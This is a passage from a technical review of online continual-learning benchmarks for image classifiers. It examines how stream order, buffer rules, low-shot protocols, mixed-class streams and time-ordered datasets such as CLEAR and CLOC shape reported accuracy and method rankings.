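The queue, the simplest rule, is the best limited buffer on both datasets when frames are shuffled, but one of the worst under class-instance order. An experimenter who tested only the shuffled stream would choose the queue, which scores 0.205 below ExStream on CORe50 under class-instance order.

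The queue's decline probably has two causes. In a shuffled stream, the queue's contents are varied and keep changing, which Hayes and colleagues compare to ordinary training on small random batches. In a class-ordered stream, a class's queue stops changing when the class ends. The first class on iCubWorld is followed by about 5,400 frames of other classes, and after each one the network trains again on the same stored examples. Time order also makes the contents less varied. An iCubWorld video has about 200 frames, so a queue of 128 or fewer ends up holding only frames of the last object in its class. The queue scores lowest in class-instance order, which has both problems.

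ExStream suits video because merging two neighbouring frames loses little information. However, online k-means does slightly better on CORe50 under class-instance order, scoring 0.892, and clearly better under class-iid order.

The averages also hide the effect of buffer size. All the rules worked well with large buffers, the largest of which could hold over 40% of each class's training frames. The REMIND paper later found that a queue did about as well as random replacement, but REMIND's buffer was so large that few stored examples had to be replaced.

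### Later comparisons under all four orders

In earlier tests on CORe50, order seemed to make no difference to REMIND, which had an Omega of 0.980 for instance order and 0.979 for class-instance order. *Streaming LifeLong Learning With Any-Time Inference* (Banerjee, Verma and Namboodiri, 2023) tested it with much less memory. The paper kept every frame of each video, which gave nearly 120,000 training images, and let each replay method store 1,000 examples, under 1% of the total. REMIND's Omega fell to 0.854 for instance order and 0.783 for class-instance order. The backbone and frame rate had also changed, so memory may not account for the whole drop, but REMIND's earlier results don't carry over to a small buffer.

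Banerjee and colleagues' own method, BaSiL, scored 0.982 and 0.938 on the same two streams. It keeps a probability distribution over its classifier's weights and penalises large changes to that distribution. It also replays stored examples and trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on them.

The best storage rule again depended on the stream. The paper compared a rule that always removes an example from the largest class with one that removes examples at random but is more likely to pick from large classes. Both rules are also more likely to remove examples the network already handles well. With uniform replay, the random rule led by 0.084 on iCubWorld under class-instance order and by 0.029 under instance order. On class-iid ImageNet images, the largest-class rule led by 0.037.

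The unprotected baseline in this comparison is uninformative. On CORe50 its Omega was 0.1145 under both iid and instance order. Multiplying that by the offline model's average accuracy of 87.33% gives 10%, which is chance accuracy for ten classes. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the baselines' poor results to severe forgetting, but this network hadn't learned the classes even from a shuffled stream.

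Their instance order may also be milder than the original. The offline model has the same average accuracy on CORe50 for iid and instance order, which suggests the tests included all ten classes from the start. That would fit the group's 2021 paper, whose instance-ordered stream began with offline training on a random sample of the frames.

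## What does training on one video per class test?

Hayes and Kanan's low-shot instance order cuts the OpenLORIS stream from about a hundred videos per class to one. The learner must then recognise the 40 objects from those videos under new conditions, as well as other objects of the same classes.

OpenLORIS has 121 objects, or about three per class. If each has the same number of test images, about a third of the test images show an object from the 40 training videos, and the rest show objects that were not in training. In the full instance order, every test object apparently also appears in training. Switching to one video per class therefore makes the test harder as well as removing most of the training data.

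A learner that recognised every image of the 40 familiar objects and nothing else would score 33%. The best average in Hayes and Kanan's study was 48.8%. Even that learner would need to get nearly a quarter of the other images right to reach 48.8%, so learners do pick up something about the class as a whole from one video.

### From thousands of videos to forty

These are the final accuracies in per cent, averaged over five backbones and three permutations. The last column gives the low-shot score as a share of the full score.

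| Learner | All videos | One video per class | Fall in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 89.8 | 12.3 | 77.5 | 14% |
| Perceptron | 86.9 | 18.0 | 68.9 | 21% |
| SLDA | 97.3 | 45.5 | 51.8 | 47% |
| Replay, 2 per class | 93.7 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 47% |
| Replay, 20 per class | 95.2 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 51% |
| NCM | 80.8 | 48.2 | 32.6 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | 48.4 | 28.8 | 19.6 | 60% |
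| Streaming one-vs-rest | 53.2 | 34.3 | 18.9 | 64% |

Fine-tuning beats NCM by 9.0 points when trained on all the videos but trails it by 35.9 points when trained on one video per class. Hayes and Kanan attribute this drop, and the perceptron's, to poor generalisation. However, no class reappears after its one video in the low-shot order, so both learners may also have forgotten earlier classes.

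### Poor generalisation or forgetting?

NCM gives a first estimate of how much the loss of data matters. Its final class averages don't depend on the order of the examples, so its 32.6-point drop must come from having less data and less varied data. Fine-tuning dropped by 77.5 points, and the extra 44.9 points could come from forgetting.

That subtraction is too simple, however, because some classifiers lose more accuracy than others when they have less data. Streaming one-vs-rest and naive Bayes can't forget in this way either, and they fell by only about 19 points. SLDA, which is almost independent of order, fell by 51.8. A learner that makes good use of thousands of videos can lose more accuracy without them. The loss of data alone may likewise have lowered fine-tuning's accuracy by more than 32.6 points. Still, the four classifiers that are insensitive to order kept between 47% and 64%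 of their accuracy, while fine-tuning kept 14%.

Replay provides better evidence, because it uses the same gradient step as fine-tuning, on the same features and the same 40 videos. The smaller buffer holds 80 images, two for each class by the end of the stream, and raises accuracy from 12.3% to 43.9%. The stored images are frames from the training videos, so they show no new objects, backgrounds or lighting. If narrow data were the main reason for fine-tuning's low score, repeating a few of the same frames should not have helped this much.

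The scores with individual backbones also suggest forgetting. The table compares fine-tuning on three streams in which no class returns. Places-365 has thousands of varied photographs per class, so narrow data can't explain why fine-tuning fails there. F-SIOL-310 is a small set of household photographs.

| Backbone | Fine-tuning, Places-365, class-iid | Fine-tuning, OpenLORIS, low-shot | Fine-tuning, F-SIOL-310, 5 images per class | NCM, OpenLORIS, low-shot |
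|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 46.3 |
| MobileNet-v3 (small) | 0.7 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 44.2 |
| MobileNet-v3 (large) | 0.9 | 6.7 | 22.9 | 47.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.1 | 23.8 | 41.5 | 51.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.3 | 23.6 | 48.4 | 51.4 |

The backbones rank almost identically on all three streams, with the two EfficientNets far ahead on each. Whatever makes fine-tuning fail on Places-365 probably also makes it fail in low-shot order. With ResNet-18, fine-tuning scores 3.0%, barely above the 2.5% that a learner would average by giving the same answer for every image, while NCM scores 46.3% with the same features and videos.

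In their paper on Intel's Loihi 2 chip (revised October 2026), Hajizada and colleagues measured forgetting directly. They used EfficientNet-B0 and one clip per class, and tested after each clip. The average drop from each class's peak was 0.65 for fine-tuning, 0.55 for the perceptron and 0.11 for their own method, Continually Learning Prototypes (CLP).

A loss of 0.65 means that fine-tuning's peak accuracy per class averaged at least 65%, even though the test images include conditions and objects missing from the training clip. The loss doesn't measure only lost knowledge, because a bias towards the latest class also raises peak accuracy.

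In the same runs, fine-tuning and replay reached their best accuracy on a class only after its clip had ended. This seems odd for fine-tuning, which never sees the class again. One possible explanation is that later clips lower the scores of older, dominant classes more than the score of the weakly learned new class, because each gradient step lowers the scores of wrong classes in proportion to their current probability. The new class would then outscore the older ones for a while.

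Too little training is therefore a third possible cause of low accuracy. The low-shot stream has about 4,400 frames, 1% of the full stream, and fine-tuning makes one update on each frame. Replay makes the same number of updates but uses up to 51 images in each, so part of its advantage over fine-tuning could come from training on more images.

### The missing control

A further run on the same 40 videos, with all their frames shuffled together, would separate the effect of order from the effect of the data. The learner would get the same images and the same number of updates, but every class would appear throughout the stream. If fine-tuning scored about 45% on this stream, the order would account for about 33 points of its failure. If it stayed near 12%, the cause would be the narrow data or the short training, and training for several passes over the shuffled frames would show which.

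Neither Hayes and Kanan nor Loo and colleagues report such a run. Hajizada and colleagues kept the frames unshuffled, and so did *Continual Learning for Autonomous Robots* (Hajizada, Swaminathan and Sandamirskaya, 2024), which introduced CLP and tested it on the same low-shot order. The replay results suggest that the shuffled score would be much closer to 45% than to 12%, but that is a prediction.

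The control would not measure how much the learner loses by seeing one object per class instead of three, or one recording condition instead of several. An experimenter could measure that by keeping the number of frames at 4,400 but drawing them from many videos. NCM would suit this test because its result would not depend on frame order.

### What one video leaves out

Narrow training data can make a good classifier perform poorly. SLDA beats NCM by 16.5 points when trained on all the videos but trails it by 2.7 when trained on one per class. Both use the same class averages, so the difference must come from SLDA's covariance matrix.

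Suppose there are two features, shape and colour, and the average mug is at (0, 0) and the average hat at (4, 1). Each training video shows one object from changing angles. Shape therefore varies a lot, with a variance of 1, and colour hardly at all, with a variance of 0.01. A test image then shows a mug of another colour, at (0, 0.8). NCM measures a distance of 0.8 to the mug average and about 4 to the hat average, and correctly answers "mug". SLDA divides each squared difference by the variance of that feature:

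$$d^2_{\text{mug}} = \frac{0.8^2}{0.01} = 64, \qquad d^2_{\text{hat}} = \frac{4^2}{1} + \frac{0.2^2}{0.01} = 20.$$

SLDA answers "hat" because the videos didn't show that mugs come in different colours. If the training data had included mugs and hats of many colours and the variance of colour had been 1, the values would have been 0.64 and 16.04, and SLDA would have answered correctly.

This is an invented case, but results with more videos fit it. In a second experiment, Hajizada and colleagues gave the learners 25 rounds of training, each with one random video from every class. The first round resembles low-shot order, and in later rounds all the classes return. These are the final accuracies in per cent:

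| Learner | 1 video per class | 25 videos per class |
|---|---|---|
| CLP | 57.0 | 93.0 |
| Replay | 55.1 | 90.8 |
| SLDA | 54.8 | 96.2 |
| NCM | 53.1 | 84.5 |

With one video per class, all four learners are within 4 points of each other in accuracy, and each has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points between runs. With 25 videos, the spread is almost 12 points, and SLDA is the most accurate. Low-shot accuracy can show that a learner forgets, but it barely distinguishes between learners that don't.

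SLDA did at least as well as NCM in this experiment, even with one video per class. Hajizada and colleagues scaled the feature vectors to the same length for both classifiers and regularised SLDA's matrix differently, which may have prevented the worst effects of tiny variances. NCM's gain of 31.4 points is close to the 32.6 points it lost in Hayes and Kanan's study, although 25 videos are about a quarter of those available for an average class, so most of the benefit of additional videos seems to come from the first few dozen.

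CLP differs from NCM mainly in keeping several prototypes per class instead of one average. It compares each new image with all the prototypes and updates only the closest one. If that prototype has the right label, it moves towards the image, and otherwise it moves away:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu \pm \frac{1}{g}\,z.$$

The number $g$ starts at 1, rises by 1 after each correct prediction and falls by 1 after each mistake, but never below 1. After ten correct predictions, a prototype therefore moves with a weight of 1/11, so it changes little when the stream turns to other classes. If no prototype is similar enough to the image, CLP stores the image as a new prototype.

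The number of prototypes roughly indicates how much variety the data contain. In the 2024 paper, CLP learned 20 classes without labels after learning 20 others with labels. One video of each new class produced 54 new prototypes, fewer than three per class. Five videos per class produced 193, ten produced 292, and the full training data produced 602. By this measure, one video covers about a tenth of the variety in a class.

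Better classifiers have not closed the gap between low-shot training and training on all the videos. In 2024, CLP reached 54.1% in low-shot order and 99.1% with all the videos. Averaged over the five backbones, Loo and colleagues' classifier scored 49.8% in low-shot order, one point above replay, and 99.2% with all the videos. With EfficientNet-B0 alone, replay scored higher in low-shot order, at 52.9% to 51.1%.

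### Five or ten photographs per class

*F-SIOL-310* (Ayub and Wagner, 2021) limits the number of images, but limits the number of objects less severely. Ayub and Wagner placed 11 to 17 different objects per class on a table in front of a Baxter robot, whose arm camera took two pictures of each. The classes include combs, forks, lipsticks and toothbrushes, and some of the objects are small or transparent.

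Hayes and Kanan and Loo and colleagues both tested online learners on this dataset in class-iid order. These are the final accuracies in per cent, averaged over the backbones:

| Learner | Loo and colleagues, 5 images | Loo and colleagues, 10 images | Hayes and Kanan, 5 images | Hayes and Kanan, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 27.0 | 25.1 | 28.0 | 24.1 |
| Perceptron | 25.3 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
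| Replay | 60.0 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 72.6 |
| NCM | 87.6 | 89.8 | 85.1 | 91.5 |
| SLDA | 88.9 | 93.1 | 88.8 | 94.7 |

Doubling the data helped NCM and SLDA in both studies but didn't help fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did worse with all five backbones in Hayes and Kanan's results, and didn't improve with any backbone in Loo and colleagues'. If fine-tuning's only problem were a lack of varied examples, ten images should have worked better than five. Forgetting explains the result more easily, because training longer on each class does more damage to what the model learned about earlier ones. The declines are small and each study used only three permutations, so the evidence that fine-tuning didn't improve is stronger than the evidence that it got worse.

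Replay's weak results here seem more likely to come from too little training than from forgetting, since the stream allows only 110 or 220 updates. Hayes and Kanan attribute them to forgetting, because replay had too few chances to repeat old examples. But their buffer held two images per class, 44 in total, and the same number per class worked well on OpenLORIS, where the runs of each class were much longer. When the runs on F-SIOL-310 doubled in length, accuracy rose by 15.3 points with the same buffer size.

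NCM averages 48.2% on OpenLORIS with about 110 video frames per class, and does far better on F-SIOL-310 with five photographs per class. This suggests that the number of different objects matters more than the number of images, but F-SIOL-310 also has fewer classes and a more uniform background.

The split between training and test images also affects how hard the test is. Ayub and Wagner kept the objects in the two sets separate. Hayes and Kanan chose training images at random, as did Loo and colleagues, so one of the two pictures of an object can be in the training set and the other in the test set. With about 28 images per class, around 18% of the test images show a training object in the five-image version and 37% in the ten-image version. Some of the improvement in NCM and SLDA may therefore come from an easier test.

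Ayub and Wagner's experiment comes closest to the missing control, because it includes both sequential and joint training on the same few images. It added two classes at a time and trained for 40 passes at each step. With five images per class and a ResNet-18 backbone, a classifier trained on all the classes so far averaged 82.1% over the tests, and a network trained only on the newest classes averaged 18.7%. With ten images per class, the averages were 89.2% and 22.1%. A learner that recognised the newest two classes perfectly and nothing else would average about 27%, so the sequential network apparently retained almost nothing.

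These gaps of more than 60 points overstate the effect of order. The joint classifier used fixed features, while the sequential network apparently changed its features as it learned. iCaRL, a replay method, averaged only 19.4% and 19.0% even though it could keep every earlier image in this experiment. Lack of access to old data can't explain such low accuracy, so retraining a network on so few images must itself have lowered accuracy.

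Centroid-based concept learning (CBCL), which uses fixed features and summarises each class by a few averages, scored 80.6% and 86.6% without keeping old images, close to joint training. CBCL and the joint classifier each lost about 12 points when Ayub and Wagner replaced the ImageNet backbone with one trained on CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset. A high score after five images therefore depends heavily on what the backbone learned beforehand.

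### Few-shot class-incremental learning

Few-shot class-incremental learning gives the learner much more data at the start than low-shot order does, despite the similar name. It begins with a large base session, and smaller sessions then add new classes. In the usual version of CIFAR-100, the base session has 60 classes with 500 images each. Eight more sessions each add five classes, with five images per class. The network can train on each session's data repeatedly, and the final test covers all 100 classes.

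Most of the final score therefore depends on classes with plenty of data. A network that stopped learning after the base session could keep its accuracy on 60 of the 100 classes. *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods under common conditions. The best, SAVC, began with 80.5% on the base classes. If it had learned nothing more and forgotten nothing, it would have finished with 48.3% across all 100 classes. It finished with 54.7%, so the eight later sessions added only 6.4 points.

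Kim and colleagues also ran the control that is missing from low-shot order, training on all the data together. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100 in per cent:

| Training | Base classes | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard joint training | 78.8 | 1.9 | 48.1 |
| Joint training adjusted for imbalance | 70.5 | 32.5 | 55.3 |
| SAVC | 76.5 | 22.2 | 54.7 |
| YourSelf | 56.0 | 37.3 | 48.5 |

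Joint training almost never recognised the new classes, even though it has no earlier session to forget, because each base class had a hundred times as many images as each new one. The ratio is only about six to one on CUB-200, the set of bird photographs, where standard joint training reached 40.1% on the new classes.

To correct for the imbalance, Kim and colleagues pasted parts of images from rare classes into other training images, adjusted the loss for class size and changed the optimiser to favour rare classes. Pasting raised overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.1% to 50.1%, adding the adjusted loss raised it to 55.5%, and changing the optimiser as well raised it to 55.8%.

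Overall accuracy can hide how differently methods perform on old and new classes. Standard joint training and YourSelf, a method that adapts the network in later sessions, are 0.4 points apart overall, but YourSelf is 35.4 points better on the new classes and 22.8 points worse on the old ones. Separate scores for the two groups matter just as much for methods from 2026, such as the tuned class prototypes of *Unlocking Prototype Potential* or the prompts that *CASP* uses to steer a network's attention.

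The 2024 CLP paper criticises this setting because real devices don't receive new classes in regular batches that they can train on repeatedly. Its own experiment keeps the large base session but uses a single pass. CLP first learned 20 OpenLORIS classes from all their labelled videos, then learned 20 new classes from unlabelled videos, and a user labelled the new prototypes at the end.

Accuracy on the new classes was 30.7% after one video per class, 65% after five, 76% after ten and 87.7% after all of them. Accuracy on the original classes stayed at about 99%, falling by at most 0.3 points. Because the paper reports the two groups separately, the cause of the low early scores is much clearer than in low-shot order. CLP still recognized the old classes but hadn't seen enough of the new ones.

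## What do partly mixed streams and streams in natural time order add?

A household robot would rarely encounter a fully shuffled stream or one in which no class ever returns. It might see mugs, then hats, then mugs again, at irregular intervals. Some benchmarks imitate this by mixing classes to a chosen degree, and others present photographs in the order people uploaded them.

### CORe50's three protocols

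Lomonaco and Maltoni published CORe50 with three ways of dividing its training videos into batches. In all three, each of the 50 objects is a separate class, so "new instances" here means new recordings of a known object. The test set is always the same three recording sessions of all 50 objects.

In the new-instances protocol, each of the eight batches is one recording session with every object in it. The objects are mixed, but the backgrounds arrive one after another. In the new-classes protocol, the first batch contains all eight training videos of each of ten objects, and each of the next eight batches contains all eight videos of each of five new objects. No object appears in more than one batch. The third protocol, new instances and classes, divides the data by both session and object. Its first batch has one video of each of ten objects, and each of the 78 later batches has one video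 of each of five objects, which may be familiar or new.

When only the recordings were new, plain fine-tuning came fairly close to the accuracy of a network retrained on all the data so far. When the objects were new, the fine-tuned network forgot the old ones completely. On the mixed protocol, Lomonaco and Maltoni's own method, CWR, reached about half the accuracy of retraining.

Lomonaco, Maltoni and Pellegrini (2019), in *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches*, point out that almost all the classes in the mixed protocol had appeared within the first 10 to 15 of its 79 batches, after which it behaved much like the new-instances protocol. Random assignment makes this likely. If an object is missing from the first batch, its eight videos are distributed among the other 78, and the chance that all eight fall after the fifteenth batch is only about 19%. On average,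 about 42 of the 50 objects will have appeared by the fifteenth batch.

The revised protocol, NICv2, draws an earliest starting point for each object and then places the object's videos at random after that point. This spreads the objects' first appearances over much more of the stream. NICv2 has three versions, with 79, 196 or 391 batches. Each batch after the first contains five, two or one videos, respectively, so the number of videos per batch sets the degree of mixing.

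The version with 391 batches is close to instance order, since the learner gets one video of one object at a time and the object can return later. It is also an early example of what was later called class-incremental learning with repetition, in which new classes keep arriving and old ones come back. But the learner is allowed to go through each video several times, which a strict online learner cannot do.

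### Which learners survive smaller batches?

Plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation did fairly well with 79 batches, much worse with 196, and failed to learn with 391. SLDA stayed stable in all three versions. CWR\*, a revision of CWR, did better than SLDA throughout and lost only a little accuracy as the batches shrank.

CWR\* trains a temporary copy of the output weights on each batch and then merges only the weights of the classes in that batch into a permanent copy. It discards the changes to every other class, so a long run of mugs cannot push down the permanent weights for hats. If $w_j$ are the permanent weights of class $j$ and $\tilde{w}_j$ the temporary ones after centring, the merging step is

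$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{r\,w_j + \tilde{w}_j}{r+1}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{past}}}{n_{\text{now}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{past}}$ and $n_{\text{now}}$ count the images of that class in earlier batches and in the current one. After 900 earlier images, a batch of 300 gets a weight of 37%. An ordinary average would give it 25%, and the square root is there to keep late batches from counting for too little.

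AR1\* also trains the rest of the network, while protecting important weights. It outperformed CWR\* when the stream was split into 79 batches, but its advantage shrank as the batches got smaller and disappeared at 391 batches. Lomonaco and colleagues suspect that updates on so few similar images overfit the network to the current video. Training more of the network therefore helps only if the stream is mixed enough, which is consistent with the earlier CORe50 results for fine-tuning.

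AR1\*'s accuracy on the 391 batches at first stayed below 17%. Batch normalisation was the cause, although Lomonaco and colleagues initially blamed the lack of other classes in each batch. When they replaced batch normalisation with batch renormalisation, which uses long-run averages instead of those of the current images, AR1\* reached between 55% and 65% across the three versions, compared with about 85% for retraining on everything. A collapse in accuracy on a video stream may therefore come from a standard network component and be weak evidence about the learning method.

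The *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* ran the same entries on the new-instances protocol and on the 391-batch stream. These are some of the final accuracies in per cent:

| Entry | New instances, 8 batches | Mixed, 391 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 66 | 2 |
| Replay baseline | 64 | 74 |
| AR1\* with replay | 75 | 71 |
| Team Jodelet (frozen backbone, one pass) | 84 | 83 |
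| Team UT_LG (the overall winner) | 91 | 91 |
| Team Noobmaster | 85 | 47 |

Fine-tuning scores 2 points above replay in the first column and 72 points below it in the second. The order of the data explains only part of this change. The replay baseline stored 20 images per batch, or 160 images over 8 batches and 7,820 over 391, so its memory was almost fifty times larger on the harder stream. The larger memory probably also explains why replay overtook AR1\*.

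The organisers report average accuracies of about 82% and 72% for the two tracks, but those averages include the baselines and different sets of teams. The seven teams that entered both tracks averaged 88% and 81%, and without Noobmaster the difference is only 2 points. All the teams used pretrained networks, and every team on the mixed track used replay. With pretraining and replay, the smaller batches reduced most teams' accuracy very little.

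### Blurred class boundaries

While NICv2 brings back whole videos, another family of benchmarks starts from class-incremental tasks and places some individual images in other tasks. The simplest version is Blurry-K, in which up to K% of one task's training data may appear in other tasks. *CBA* (2023) sets K to 10.

*Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021) introduced i-Blurry, which has two kinds of classes. "Disjoint" classes appear in only one task, while "blurry" classes can appear in more than one. The parameter N is the percentage of classes that are disjoint, and M sets how widely the blurry classes are spread across tasks. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) describes M as the number of images that each infrequent blurry class contributes to a task. The other blurry classes in that task are frequent,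 and which ones are frequent changes from task to task.

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with ten tasks and M = 10, a blurry class has 410 images in its main task and 10 in each of the other nine. At M = 50, it has 50 images in every task, and if all classes were blurry, the stream would be practically shuffled. Setting N = 100 gives ordinary class-incremental learning, in which no class returns in a later task.

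In i-Blurry, every task has the same number of disjoint classes and the same number of blurry ones. *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (2023) introduces Si-Blurry, a stream in which both numbers vary from task to task. According to *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), the Si-Blurry generator assigns classes to tasks at random, then takes a fixed proportion of the blurry classes' images and shuffles them across all the tasks. The uneven tasks add class imbalance, so a low score may come from poor learning of rare classes as well as from forgetting.

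N and M values aren't directly comparable between i-Blurry and Si-Blurry. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) uses Si-Blurry with N = 50 and M = 10, the same values as in the i-Blurry example above. But if M is a percentage here, as the description of Si-Blurry suggests, only 50 of a CIFAR-100 class's 500 images go into the shuffle, whereas 90 were outside the main task in the i-Blurry example.

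Whether rankings change with the degree of mixing is a separate matter, which *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) tested on CIFAR-10. It measured mixing by the average number of different classes in each small batch that arrives. A value of 1 means that the classes come one after another. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs with a small replay memory:

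| Classes per batch | Plain replay | DER++ | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 44.5 | 47.9 |

DER++ is replay that also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on stored images. An experimenter who ran only the class-ordered stream would have ranked it last, 2.8 points behind plain replay. But DER++ is 5.4 points ahead when each batch has two classes, and the two methods are level when each has five. *CBA* also found DER++ ahead on a lightly blurred CIFAR-10 stream, by 49.3% to 44.2% with 200 stored images.

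ER-ACE and ER-AML take the first two places at every level of mixing. ER-ACE updates on new images without pushing down the scores of classes absent from the batch, and ER-AML applies a similar idea to comparisons between pairs of images. ER-AML's lead over plain replay does vary. It rises from 10.9 points at one class to 19.7 at three, then falls to 13.5 at five, so testing only one and five classes would have missed its largest lead.

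### Mixed tasks for multimodal language models

*StrLoRA* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar stream for language models that accept images. The stream has 25 chunks of 2,000 examples each. Every chunk draws on a random selection of 1 to 11 datasets, in varying proportions, so a task can fade out and come back. The usual benchmarks, in contrast, train such a model on one dataset at a time, such as questions about photographs and then questions about charts.

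All the main methods in the comparison freeze the base model and train small added modules. MoELoRA has several of these modules, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes. SMoLoRA uses separate routers for understanding the image and for following the instruction. On a benchmark with one task at a time, SMoLoRA had a mean final accuracy of 54.9%, compared with 40.8% for MoELoRA. On the mixed stream, SMoLoRA scored 51.4% to MoELoRA's 60.2% with one base model, and 46.4% to 48.5% with another. It also did worse than a single shared module with no router.

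Che and colleagues attribute this to routers designed for training stages that each contain one task. When the tasks are mixed, such a router sends very different examples to the experts in nearly the same proportions. Their method, StrLoRA, chooses experts by the text of the instruction, which identifies the task more clearly than the image does. On the mixed stream, it scored 61.9% and 51.0% with the two base models, the best result for each.

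The reversal suggests that mixing may affect the ranking, but the two benchmarks also differ in their base models, datasets and scoring. Che and colleagues don't vary the number of datasets per chunk systematically, so we can't tell from their results how much mixing it takes to change the ranking.

### Photographs in the order people uploaded them

In all these streams, an experimenter decides when classes return. Cossu and colleagues call a stream artificial if it comes from feeding an existing dataset to a model in pieces, and natural if the data arrive as the world produces them. Benchmarks with timestamps are a compromise because they replay a recorded natural stream.

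Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, took 7.8 million Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014, sorted them by upload date and divided them into 11 equal periods. Ten of these periods have labelled images, with 300 for each of the same 11 classes. The classes include cameras, computers and cosplay, whose appearance changed over the decade. Cameras, for example, came to include smartphones.

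The usual test shuffles the images of one period, trains on 70% of them and tests on the other 30%. In practice, a model has to deal with photographs taken after its training ended. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested each model on the following period. If $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on period $j$ after training on period $i$, their score is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} R_{i,i+1},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled periods. These entries lie just to the right of the diagonal in the table of accuracies.

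The shuffled split gave the higher accuracy for all 18 combinations of method and network. The difference was 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points for networks trained from scratch, and 0.5 to 1.2 points for linear classifiers on features learned beforehand from unlabelled photographs. This inflation is small when the test is only one period ahead, but it grows as the time between training and testing increases. One classifier trained on the first period fell from 90% accuracy on that period to 82% on the tenth.

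Testing on the next period also leaves more data for training, because every image serves first as test data and then as training data. For plain replay, the extra training data raised next-period accuracy from 75.6% to 78.1%. However, no unseen images remain from earlier periods, so the experimenter can no longer measure forgetting.

Forgetting was hardly a problem on CLEAR. Lin and colleagues updated a linear classifier only from a memory of stored images. When the memory held just the latest period, the classifier scored 91.6% on that period and 91.7% on earlier ones. When the memory was spread evenly over all periods, the scores were 89.5% and 90.6%. Every period contains all the classes, so training on the newest images also refreshes what the classifier learned earlier. For the same reason, a simple queue worked well on shuffled object videos. CLEAR tests how well a learner keeps up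 with gradual change, so a good score is only weak evidence that it would remember a class that stopped appearing.

### A predictor that never looks at the image

CLOC, from *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), is much larger and finer-grained. It has 39 million Flickr photographs in time order, and the learner has to say in which of some 700 regions each was taken. The main score is next-example accuracy, usually called online accuracy. The learner predicts the label of each new image, then receives the correct label and trains on it. Cossu and colleagues call this procedure prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation. If $f_{s-1}$ is the learner just before it receives label $y_s$, the score after $t$ images is

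$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[f_{s-1}(x_s) = y_s].$$

This needs no separate test set, and a learner that adapts quickly should do well. But people upload photographs in albums, so neighbouring images often come from the same place and have the same label. A predictor can exploit these repeated labels without learning anything about images.

iCubWorld's instance-ordered stream has about 6,000 frames in 30 object videos, and the label can change only between videos. A rule that always predicts that each frame has the same label as the one before would be right more than 99% of the time. On a shuffled stream of the same ten classes, it would be right about 10% of the time.

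Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested such a rule on two natural streams, CLOC and CGLM. CGLM contains 460,000 landmark photographs from Wikimedia Commons in 10,788 classes. Their blind classifier predicts the most common label among the last $k$ examples without using the image. On CGLM it scored 50% by repeating the last label ($k = 1$), while random guessing scores 0.01%. On CLOC it scored 17% with $k = 10$, compared with 2% for random guessing.

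Neural networks can learn the same shortcut. Hammoud and colleagues designed a network, OverAdapt, to do this by freezing a strong pretrained backbone and training only the output layer on the most recent images. On CGLM, it beat the best existing method they tested by more than 30 points. They then varied its design and measured how well the final network recognised images from the whole past stream. The figures are percentages, with CGLM before the slash and CLOC after it.

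| Images used for training | Part that learns | Next-example accuracy | Accuracy on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | Output layer (OverAdapt) | 82 / 27 | 5 / 1 |
| Most recent | Whole network | 78 / 24 | 7 / 1 |
| Random past images | Whole network | 34 / 14 | 42 / 18 |

The choice of training images affects the results most. Training on recent images more than doubles next-example accuracy on CGLM but leaves the network almost unable to recognize earlier landmarks. The backbone in the first row had more pretraining than those in the other two, so the small gap between the first and second rows doesn't show that freezing helps.

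Hammoud and colleagues proposed near-future accuracy to remove the shortcut. The learner trains as before, but the test image comes $S$ places further along the stream:

$$a_t = \mathbf{1}[f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}].$$

They used the smallest $S$ at which the blind classifier did no better than chance, which was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. A larger value would let the data change too much between training and testing. If CLOC's photographs were spread evenly over a decade, 16,384 images would be about a day and a half of uploads, which is long enough for most albums to end but too short for what people photograph to change much.

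Hammoud and colleagues report that changing the metric reversed the ranking. The networks trained on recent images lost about 70 points on CGLM, while those trained on random past images scored about the same as before and led by a wide margin. Methods designed to retain old knowledge also did well. A replay method with a modified output layer, originally meant for offline continual learning, had the highest near-future accuracy when computation was plentiful, at 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. Much of the apparent conflict between rapid adaptation and good memory on these streams came from the metric.

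This casts doubt on some earlier results for CLOC. For example, *Real Time Evaluation* (2023) found that plain replay was the best method for online adaptation on CLOC, but acknowledged that correlations in time may have favoured it.

Hammoud and colleagues are not certain that near-future accuracy measures rapid adaptation, and they acknowledge that their check removes only the agreement between labels. Images taken close together may still resemble each other in lighting, camera or season.

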